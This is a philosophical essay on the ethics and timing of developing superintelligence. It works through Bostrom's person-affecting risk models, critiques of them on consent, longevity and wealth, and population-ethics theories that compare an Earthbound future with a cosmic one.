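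L(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1/m₁ years that follow. To find the best time, we set the derivative of L to zero and cancel the common factors, which leaves

m₁ − m₀ + p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = 0

and therefore

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

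If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year. Then r is 0.223, the bracketed term is 5.11, its logarithm is 1.63, and the best wait is 7.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. Roughly 17% of the people now alive die during the wait, but waiting gives an expected remaining life of about 1,060 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 40 for never launching.

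If any wait is worthwhile, the risk at the best launch date is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the starting risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves people's prospects more than another year of ordinary deaths reduces them. The first model's 97% is the special case in which safety work achieves nothing, so r is zero. In the worked case, launching at a 97% risk would be a serious mistake by the model's own standard.

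An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Starting again from a 50% risk, if the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because most people would die before the risk fell enough to justify waiting. At 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years and the remaining risk is 32%. At 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years and the remaining risk is 1%. Bostrom also considers models in which safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best policy is often what he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

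### Discounting, quality of life, risk and priority

Bostrom tests the result by changing how people value their years. He focuses mostly on timing, but the same assumptions also affect the choice between now and never, often more than they affect timing. The table shows the results of his formulas for both, with the worked case in the last two columns. Each row after the second keeps the assumptions of the row above.

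| How people value their years | Highest tolerable risk if the alternative is never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 5.6 years | 14% |
| Moderate risk aversion | 61% | 6.5 years | 12% |

Discounting here means caring less about a year simply because it is further away. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice the shorter one. Someone who discounts at this rate, expects no improvement in quality of life, and thinks that the risk is 50% and will never fall should prefer to forgo superintelligence out of self-interest alone.

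A better life after the launch, by contrast, justifies accepting more risk, but only up to a point. With the same discounting, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 20% in the worked case, because the better that life would be, the more important it is to reach it safely. Risk aversion reflects the idea that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In his middle setting, which he takes from studies of health choices, twice as many years are worth about 1.7 times as much.

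People's interests also conflict in ways that the average doesn't show. If the worked case applied to someone with ten years left, the best launch date for that person would be after 2.2 years, at a 31% risk. For someone with sixty years left, it would be after nine years, when the risk was below 7%. The old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average. He rejects the "full cup" view, on which life much beyond seventy adds little, though he agrees that it would favour considerably longer delays.

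### Whether the total view supports delay

Someone who holds the total view may dismiss these losses, since a few decades of ordinary deaths matter almost nothing compared with the long-run future. An opponent of delay can reply that an asteroid strike could end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build a new one, perhaps with as much welfare as humans would have created. The total view gives no special weight to human welfare. On this argument, the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species, and without that preference the people who would die waiting for a cure have a much stronger claim.

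A utilitarian can still support delay by arguing that AIs would lack consciousness, or that badly designed ones would cause immense suffering. The opponent complains that advocates of delay seldom defend either claim, and it is fair to ask them to. But on the total view, delay loses so little value that a tiny improvement in the expected long-run outcome is enough to justify it, whoever ends up in charge. It would be surprising if a century of careful work could not achieve that.

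The argument counts more strongly against permanent renunciation. If a future without humans could still contain vast amounts of happiness, then on the total view forgoing superintelligence is worse than many outcomes that people call catastrophes. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of humanity's successors would not compensate the people they killed. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, also has a reason to resist replacement, and that reason is no weaker for being non-utilitarian.

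### What living people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation concerns people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years. He expects the person to react with disbelief rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An enthusiast could say that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström regards that as unattractive paternalism when everyone would likely die as a result. He offers no survey, and a startled reaction to a strange question is weak evidence of what people would want after thinking about it. Still, Bostrom's remark about the coin toss suggests that many would turn down gambles that raise their life expectancy.

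Häggström also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. This leads to the objection that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, which is all the model counts. Many want their children to have good lives, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they can understand. If getting what they want is good for them, a person-affecting view can count human survival for the sake of the living, without giving the unborn any weight of their own. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, and suggests that the wish to keep grandchildren safe, which favours waiting, roughly cancels the wish to save ageing parents, which favours speed. That answer does not cover the wish for humanity to continue.

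If each person values humanity's survival as much as S extra years of their own life, forgoing superintelligence is worth 40 + S years and launching it is worth (1 − x) × (1,400 + S), where x is the risk of extinction. The tolerable risk falls only from 97% to 91% if S is 100, and to 49% if S is 1,400. But if people also discount future years at 3% annually, the 40 and 1,400 years shrink to 18 and 33, and valuing survival at 30 discounted years lowers the limit to 23%. The objection therefore has only modest force against someone who values all future years equally, but much more against someone with more ordinary attitudes to time.

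The model is also narrow because it assumes that death is the worst outcome. If a failed launch instead made living people's lives as bad as a successful one would make them good, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 49%, even without discounting. Most person-affecting views would count such misery, and those that accept the procreation asymmetry would also count the misery of future people.

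Bostrom has replied that he does not think the person-affecting stance is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament" in which several theories are given weight. He also thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each component implies. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view. He adds that governments in practice come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible people equally. The paper ends by stating that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

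Häggström calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the output of a calculation. The charge is harsh, but there are some grounds for it. In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating there that this depends on a moral view he does not fully accept.

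### Killing most people to extend the lives of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand more generally for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that would certainly kill a random 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each would then give an average of 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. The simple model therefore treats this launch as an improvement, though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

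The objection is stronger for anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after. If a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone goes wrong, nobody is left, whereas the certain massacre leaves some 240 million survivors who can have children and rebuild. So the gamble seems worse than the massacre, and someone who rejects the massacre has reason to reject the gamble. The same reasoning applies at the lower risks in the later models. If risk falls by 5% a year, the equivalent massacre would kill 32% of the people alive at the launch for the benefit of the others.

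Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it omits. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equal, and that a massacre would leave a terrible inequality between victims and survivors.

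The first reply is right, but accepting it means giving up any claim that 97% is a tolerable risk in the ordinary sense. The point about inequality separates the two cases, since everybody shares the same fate in the gamble. The appeal to allowing progress is less convincing. People who launch a system they think has a large chance of killing everyone are doing something to others, even if they hope it will turn out well. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose deadly risks on people for the sake of a higher average can therefore accept all the arithmetic and still oppose the launch.

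### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that AI companies expose eight billion people to a risk without asking them. A heart patient, by contrast, normally decides whether to have the operation. The paper begins with a driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and even this driver asks the passengers.

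He admits that the medical idea of informed consent does not transfer easily. If everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and if a majority could decide, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

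This standard does not settle whether humanity should forgo superintelligence, since a well-informed majority might choose to build it. A permanent ban would also decide for people who want to take the risk, such as a dying patient. But under most accounts of consent, launching superintelligence and exposing everyone else to a risk of death for that patient's benefit needs more justification than withholding a possible treatment from the patient.

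Consent also has to cover more than one decision. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. Bostrom's models assume a single launch, so the tolerable risk in them is the total for the whole transition.

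### A loss that ends with the living

In Bostrom's model, only 8% of people now alive would still be living after a hundred years and fewer than 1% after two hundred. Giving up superintelligence for ever would therefore deprive them of hardly more than giving it up for two centuries. On the total view, however, the difference between those two choices is enormous.

The loss to the living is also limited to about 10¹³ years of life, whether the Earthbound future lasts a thousand years or a billion. People born centuries from now would miss the cure too, but because of the non-identity problem, their complaint would be against their own contemporaries, who could still have built superintelligence but chose not to.

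For a refusal to be permanent, every generation would therefore have to face the same calculation and keep refusing, though each would have old and sick people who stood to gain from ending the refusal. Bostrom describes how this might happen if the people in power are always neither very old nor very ill. It may always suit them to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them.

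## When more years or more wealth stop adding value

Bostrom calculates that living people would lose 97% of their possible good by forgoing superintelligence, and that the highest tolerable risk of extinction is also 97%. This calculation counts every extra year in full. Both figures are lower if, beyond some point, more years or more wealth add little to a person's good.

### Boredom in a very long life

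Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against endless life in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). It starts from what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a grandchild grow up. Wanting a toothache treated is not a categorical desire, because it only matters if the person will be alive anyway. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

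Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would face a dilemma. If your character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened to you. If your character changes enough for you to find new interests, it is unclear why you should care now about the future of someone so different.

An essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, sets out the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticism that Williams's argument applies just as much to very long lives as to immortal ones. Elina had had enough after 342 years. If he is right, the argument also applies to a cure for ageing, which would make life very long but not endless.

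Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that we would run out of pleasures. The philosopher Larry Temkin has played his favourite rock music from around 1970 so often that he no longer much enjoys it, and they advise him to try some new music. Forgetting would also help, since people can enjoy a book again once they have lost the details. And Elina could stop taking the elixir. If people can stop their treatment, boredom limits what a long life is worth to them but doesn't make it worse than a short one.

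Even if Williams was right, his argument barely changes Bostrom's result. If years lost all their value 300 years after the launch, a person could still expect about 270 worthwhile years at Bostrom's rate of death after a successful launch. The tolerable risk would then be 1 − 40/270, or 85%. Forgoing superintelligence would lose little only if boredom set in soon after the end of a normal lifespan.

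### Weakening ties to the future self

The second half of Williams's dilemma is the stronger objection, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan's theory makes it precise. According to McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the strength of your interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how closely you are connected to the future self who will receive it. The connection consists mainly of memories, beliefs, desires and character traits that persist in the same brain, and it normally weakens over time. This explains why death seems a smaller misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult, although the fetus loses more years. The fetus has almost no psychological connection to the life it would have had.

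McMahan does not say how fast the relation weakens. In Bostrom's model, the tolerable risk is again 69% if the relation weakens by 1% a year, but 19% if it weakens by 10% a year, which halves it about every seven years. At the faster rate, someone aged 30 has little stake today in being alive at 90, let alone 300.

But someone who is 30 now will, at 80, have a strong interest in living another ten years, and without a cure many people of that age will not. McMahan once appealed to such later interests to explain why it is wrong to injure a fetus that will survive, since the injury frustrates strong interests that the adult will have. He now thinks this explanation often fails. An injury can change a life so much that, without it, the adult would have had different work, a different partner and different friends, so she may have no reason to regret it. Someone who grows old without superintelligence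 could similarly be glad of the life she has had. But that is little comfort when she is dying, because death takes away the attachments she actually has.

### Seventy years as a full life

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is often about fairness between people. On that view, young people should have priority for treatment because they would get less than their fair share of life if they died. The fair share depends on how long people normally live, so it would rise if they normally lived to 500. In a world without superintelligence, someone who dies at 80 has therefore had their fair share, but someone who dies at 30 has not.

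The full cup view reduces the loss far more than Williams's argument does. If a 30-year-old can expect to live 35 of the 40 years left until seventy, allowing for the chance of an early death, and a successful launch would raise that to a little over 39, the tolerable risk is only 11%. People over seventy have little to gain or lose from a launch, but a failed one could deprive young people of most of the years that count. But the view limits only the number of years that count, so if the years after a launch were twice as good, the 30-year-old's tolerable risk would rise to 56%.

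Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with the problems that now come with it. Old people today often have several illnesses at once, along with pain, loneliness and failing abilities, so more years like these understandably hold little appeal. A cure for ageing would give them extra years in youthful health, with friends and family who also expected to live on. He adds that even now, many very old people want to keep living.

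For this he cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), a study of 414 patients. The researchers asked patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to have excellent health instead. On average, patients considered a year in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 68.6% would give up at most one month. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. One in five of the people who made decisions on patients' behalf underestimated the value the patient put on the year by three months or more. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time.

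These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that life has little value after seventy, though they cover only patients who could be interviewed and understood the question, and nobody asked those patients about living for centuries. The results also weaken part of Bostrom's case, because people who would give up so little time for excellent health do not seem to think it would make life vastly better. If 9.7 healthy months are worth 12 ordinary ones, a healthy month is worth about 24% more than an ordinary one. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, found a larger effect in a national sample of older Americans, who valued ten years in imperfect health as highly as 6.86 in perfect health. On those figures, a year in perfect health is worth about 46% more, still well short of Bostrom's "twice as good".

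*Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world* objects that hardly any society treats extreme longevity as a goal, and considers Bostrom's trade-off on the assumption that greatly extended life has basically no value. Bostrom observes that very few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, though he attributes this partly to the social break it involves. If extra years count for nothing, the tolerable risk in his general formula depends only on how much better superintelligence could make an ordinary year. It is zero if life gets no better after the launch and 50% if life gets twice as good.

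### Jones on growth and extinction

Wealth is the most obvious way it could do so. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He gives death a value of zero and a year of life the value

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes living better than being dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and that value has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise the value of a year above ū.

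Jones sets ū using the value economists typically put on an American life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. With a curvature of 2, the formula is u(c) = ū − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A year at today's average must be worth 6, so ū is 7. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7.

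If superintelligence makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, the gamble is worth taking only if

(1 − x) × 7 > 6

where x is the risk of extinction. So x must be below 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, however rich AI makes people. With a curvature of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is about 8%. These are ceilings on what one life can contain, not on the value of a whole population.

The 14% limit also assumes that people would never get richer without AI. Jones assumes they would get 2% richer each year, which lowers the limit to 7.1% even if AI brings infinite wealth at once. The table gives his published limits, which are the highest one-time risks of extinction worth accepting.

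| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones's calculation includes people born later, but they affect the result only through the discount rate. So the same figures apply to living people who discount their own future by 1% a year.

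A simpler model in the same paper shows how much the best choice depends on the curvature. In it, AI produces 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. With a curvature of 1, it is best to run AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to run AI at all with either curvature. Jones says he made up these risk figures for illustration.

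Jones supports a curvature of 2 by pointing to a large economic literature that uses values above 1. He also finds the alternative unappealing, since with a curvature of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Many people will share that reaction, but relying on it means choosing the curve partly for the answer it gives. The curve also describes how people value what money buys now, so its ceiling might not apply to experiences that no one can buy today but that superintelligence might make possible.

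### People who are poor now

The 14% figure assumes average American consumption. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. In his formula, a year of life with $20,000 to spend is worth 7 − 2 = 5, and the limit is 29%. With $10,000, it is worth 7 − 4 = 3, and the limit is 57%. Below about $5,700, the formula gives life a negative value, which absurdly implies that it is worse than death. The formula therefore can't be used for the world's poorest people, although they would clearly gain more from becoming rich than Americans would.

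Someone whose income rises from $10,000 to $40,000 gets three quarters of everything that more wealth could ever add. Humanity could achieve this without superintelligence, by sharing wealth more equally or through ordinary growth. But at 2% growth a year, incomes take about 70 years to quadruple, and many people who are poor today would die before then.

### Longer lives raise the limit again

In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the cut-off far more than going from 10% growth to infinite wealth, at least when the curvature is 2 or 3. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change how likely people are to be alive. The ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years.

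The 14% bound changes in the same way. If life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, as in Jones's example, and people do not discount the future, the bound becomes 1 − (6 × 100)/(7 × 200), or 57%. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, it is almost 98%. A ceiling on the value of wealth therefore does little to reduce the loss for anyone who wants to live much longer.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If the death rate also halves, the cut-off rises to 91%. Part of this rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones calculates that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50% if the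 number of births each year were fixed and the future were not discounted.

### When the loss is small

Let L be the factor by which superintelligence would multiply the years that count for a person, and Q the factor by which it would multiply their average quality. The share of that person's possible good that is lost by forgoing superintelligence is then

1 − 1/(L × Q)

To keep the loss below 10%, L × Q must be below about 1.11. If extra years have no value but wealth raises quality from 6 to 7, the loss is already 14%. If quality stays the same but the number of years that count doubles, the loss is 50%. The loss is therefore small only if extra years and extra quality both add little value. Someone who accepts the full cup view still faces a large loss if they expect a much better life after the launch, as does someone who cares little for wealth but wants another century.

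This must also be true of people who are ill or poor now. If a ten-year-old has a disease that will kill her at fifteen, and only superintelligence could have found a cure, she loses over 90% of her possible good without it, even if no year after seventy counts, because she lives five more years instead of sixty. Such losses can also make the average loss large. If nine people in ten would gain nothing from superintelligence and the tenth would gain ten times as much good as they have now, the group as a whole loses half of what it could have had. Living people therefore lose little only if extra years and extra quality add little to most lives, and humanity has other ways to relieve most of the illness and poverty that superintelligence would have relieved.

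## Counting future people without simple addition

For any population of excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even if every life in the larger one is barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers have looked for theories that avoid it. The theories below all count people who do not exist yet, so none of them relies on the claim that someone who never exists loses nothing. They differ from the total view in how they combine the welfare of many lives into the value of a whole future.

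### Four alternatives and one comparison

Let N be the number of people in a future and Q their average lifetime welfare. The total view values the future at N × Q. An online introduction, *Population Ethics*, gives formulas for the first three alternatives:

- The average view values a future at Q.
- Critical-level views, such as Broome's, value it at N × (Q − c), where c is the neutral level of welfare for an added life.
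- Variable-value views value it at Q × f(N), where f rises with N, but by less and less, and never passes a ceiling. They resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.
- Bounded views put a ceiling on the value of the whole future. A simple version is W/(W + b), where W is total welfare and b is the amount of welfare that brings a future halfway to the ceiling.

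Suppose the Earthbound future E contains 10¹⁶ lives at welfare 8, and the good future G contains 10⁵² lives at welfare 10. For the variable-value view, let f(N) be N/(N + k), so that k is the population at which f is half its upper limit. The population sizes are Bostrom's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Theory | Setting | Share of G's value that E keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | | 8 parts in 10³⁷ |
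| Critical-level | c = 5 | 6 parts in 10³⁷ |
| Average | | 80% |
| Variable-value | k = 10¹² | 80% |
| Variable-value | k = 10²⁰ | 0.008% |
| Bounded | b = 10¹⁵ | 98.8% |
| Bounded | b = 10²⁰ | 0.08% |

On the average view, population size doesn't matter. Forgoing superintelligence loses 20% of the value because lives in E go 20% less well than lives in G, and it would lose nothing if they went equally well. But Q measures whole lives, so lifespan matters. If people in G lived for 1,400 years, and each year was as good as a year in a century-long life on Earth, E would keep only 7% of G's value.

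On variable-value and bounded views, the loss depends on whether E lies beyond the point where the curve flattens. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, so E would contain 100,000 times as many people as all of history. If extra lives already add little at that scale, a long and happy stay on Earth achieves nearly all the possible value, but if the curve stays straight until 10²⁰ lives, these views agree with the total view.

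On critical-level views, as in Broome's argument, the loss turns into an astronomical gain if c is above 10.

If a failed launch means extinction, building superintelligence is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least the share that E keeps. On the bounded view with the lower setting, that share is 98.8%.

### What these views cost

The average view has few defenders. *Population Ethics* points out that, on this view, adding a million people in agony to a world with one person in agony is an improvement if the newcomers suffer very slightly less. The view also ranks a single ecstatic person above ten billion people who are almost as happy. Because it ignores population size, it makes E nearly as good as G, but it also makes a contented village as good as E.

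Variable-value views should do better, because they let numbers count when populations are small. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) test whether these views hold up at realistic population sizes. They assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and they adopt the modest principle that adding someone very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, does not make the world worse. Under these assumptions, a variable-value view that respects the principle ranks many huge populations of barely worthwhile lives above smaller populations of excellent ones. A variable-value view can avoid this ranking only by implying that adding the professor makes the world worse.

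The same dilemma appears in the comparison of E and G. With the formula used here, a future is worth N × Q/(N + k), and adding a person improves it only if that person's welfare is higher than that value. In G, with k at 10¹², the value is almost exactly 10, so adding a person at welfare 8, who lives as well as anyone in E and harms nobody, would make G worse. To avoid that result, k must be at least 2.5 × 10⁵¹, but E is then worth only 4 parts in 10³⁶ of what G is worth. A defender of variable value can accept that the extra person makes G worse, but cannot reject that result and also treat forgoing superintelligence as a small loss.

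### One component that keeps adding up

Bostrom's claim that the charge needs only one significant component of the good to keep adding up can be tested with the same numbers.

Suppose that value has a bounded part, as in the table with b at 10¹⁵, and an additive part that in E is worth only a millionth as much as the bounded part. G contains about 10³⁶ times as much welfare as E, so in G the additive part is worth about 10³⁰ times as much as the bounded part, and E has less than one part in 10³⁰ of G's value. A person could care almost entirely about goods whose value levels off, such as knowledge or cultural diversity, and still have to accept the curtailed-potential charge.

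However, this result depends on setting the weight of the additive part at the scale of the Earth. If the additive part instead makes up a millionth of G's value, E still keeps nearly 99%. Familiar cases can't help us choose the scale, because both versions give practically the same answers at the scale of the Earth. Bostrom's argument is strong against people who believe that each extra happy life adds the same amount of value in itself, but it has no force against people who think that the value of everything good levels off.

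### The beings who exist whatever humanity chooses

The calculations so far leave out everyone outside the two futures. In its usual form, the average view covers everyone who ever lives, anywhere. Suppose that Z beings with average welfare c exist whatever humanity does. Adding N future people with average welfare Q then raises the overall average by

N × (Q − c)/(N + Z)

If Z is much larger than N, the denominator is practically constant, and the value of adding people is proportional to N × (Q − c), which is the critical-level formula. An average view therefore behaves like an additive one when the background population is large enough.

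Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this for the average view and for variable-value views, and show that many egalitarian theories also come to behave like additive ones. The results cover both which outcome is better and how large the differences between outcomes are. They hold under these conditions:

- The background contains the same number of beings at each level of welfare whatever people choose, although the individuals may differ.
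- Its average welfare stays fixed as its size grows. For egalitarian theories, the whole distribution of welfare must stay fixed.
- It is large enough compared with the populations under comparison. For the average view there is an exact threshold. For variable-value views there is no general one, because f can stay nearly straight for as long as one likes.
- All populations are finite, and the theory counts beings in the past and in distant places.

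Whether the real background is large enough depends mostly on animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion alive at any time and a tenth of them dying each year. For all vertebrates over the past 500 million years, they estimate at least 5 × 10²⁰. The table shows E and G on the average view with backgrounds like these, assuming that the background's average welfare is zero. Tarsney and Thomas consider that plausible if the background consists mainly of small, short-lived animals.

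| Background | Size | Share of G's value that E keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans only | 10¹¹ | 80% |
| Past mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan | 10¹³ | 80% |
| Past mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a person | 10¹⁶ | 40% |
| Past mammals, counted fully | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2% |
| Past vertebrates, counted fully | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.0016% |

The loss is nearly total once the background outnumbers E, even if it is smaller than G, because E then barely moves the average while G still changes it greatly. Full agreement with the additive view would take more than 10⁵² background beings, which might require many alien civilisations. Their existence and welfare are both speculative. If their welfare averaged 12, E and G would both lower the overall average, G by far more, and the average view would strongly favour forgoing superintelligence.

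Supporters of the average view can resist by giving animals much less weight, as the second row shows. They can also restrict the average to beings whom present choices could still affect, which excludes the past. Tarsney and Thomas object that this restriction gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people who hold the same theory but act at different times to an outcome that both rank below another they could have reached. The restriction also might not be enough. If Earth's wild vertebrate population stayed at ten trillion for a billion years in both futures, at the same death rate, it would add 10²¹ beings to the background.

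The average view makes the case against settling the galaxies depend on how many shrews have died. This is strange, and many people will see it as a reason to reject the view. But anyone who rejects it because it makes past lives relevant even when our choices don't affect them will be drawn towards additive theories, which usually make the stakes of forgoing superintelligence enormous.

### Which theories are satisfied with a pleasant future

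In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) asks how far humanity might fall short of the best it could achieve, even if it survives. The most relevant essay here, *No Easy Eutopia*, co-written with Fin Moorhouse, gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has value 0.3, for example, if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5.

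Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. An Earthbound future at its best would look much like this, probably with fewer people. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. They conclude that most plausible theories are fussy, but for different reasons, which matter for E.

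If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, E is worth almost nothing by comparison. Even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value the reachable universe allows.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe barely changes this. The universe is probably so large that humanity could move its total value only a short way along the curve, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. E does well only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes.

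Such a theory also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. It can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling, or limit each separately and then subtract. Suppose one star system's worth of good has a value of 0.5, halfway to the ceiling of 1, and bad things count the same way in reverse. Let E contain one star system's worth of good and a hundredth as much bad, and let G extend across 10²² stars.

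| Future | Bad subtracted first | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| G, flawless | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| G, one part in 10²² bad | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| G, one part in 10²¹ bad | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify the theory with separate limits as fussy, because a cosmic civilisation would have to be almost free of bad things to count as mostly great. But a small future contains few bad things in absolute terms, so on this theory E is better than any cosmic future except a nearly flawless one. E would still have to end factory farming, whose harms Moorhouse and MacAskill think may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

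The theory that subtracts bad from good before applying its ceiling is their one easygoing candidate. With a ceiling ten times lower, it would value E at 0.91. They object that it also rates a universe with a million galaxies of misery as mostly great, if happiness elsewhere exactly balances the misery and one star system of utopia is left over. Any theory that caps the value of the difference humanity makes can also prefer one option even when another offers a better chance of reaching every level of total value.

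These are serious problems, but the unlimited theory has one closer to the real choice. As they acknowledge, it ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They also consider only theories that rank every pair of prospects, which leaves out the incomparability that Rabinowicz defends.

Their conclusion also lowers the value humanity can expect from building superintelligence. MacAskill suggests that if humanity survives, it should expect less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. On the total view this hardly matters, since a tenth of G is still about 10³⁵ times better than E. But on the average view, if the background is small, a cosmic civilisation whose lives went only a tenth as well as those in G would be much worse than E.

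### Variety

A ceiling does not guarantee that E comes close to it. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, applies a ceiling to each kind of experience. More joy of one kind adds less and less value, but it doesn't reduce what joy of a very different kind would add. This makes a varied future better than endless copies of the single best life. In a simplified version, nine kinds of experience form a three-by-three grid, and the welfare of all but the faintest experiences is shared equally between their own square and its neighbours. Each square contributes x/(x + 1), where x is the welfare that reaches it, so the future can never be worth more than 9. Endless copies of a single experience reach at most six squares, so they can never be worth more than 6.

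In the full theory, each experience reaches only a tiny part of the range, so variety matters much more. If life on Earth could reach only a tenth of the range, and every part of the range counted equally, E could never achieve more than a tenth of the possible value, however long it lasted. In a follow-up to the draft, MacAskill similarly concludes that a future full of joyful and varied lives could achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if all of them descended from human ways of living, with no alien or artificial forms of experience.

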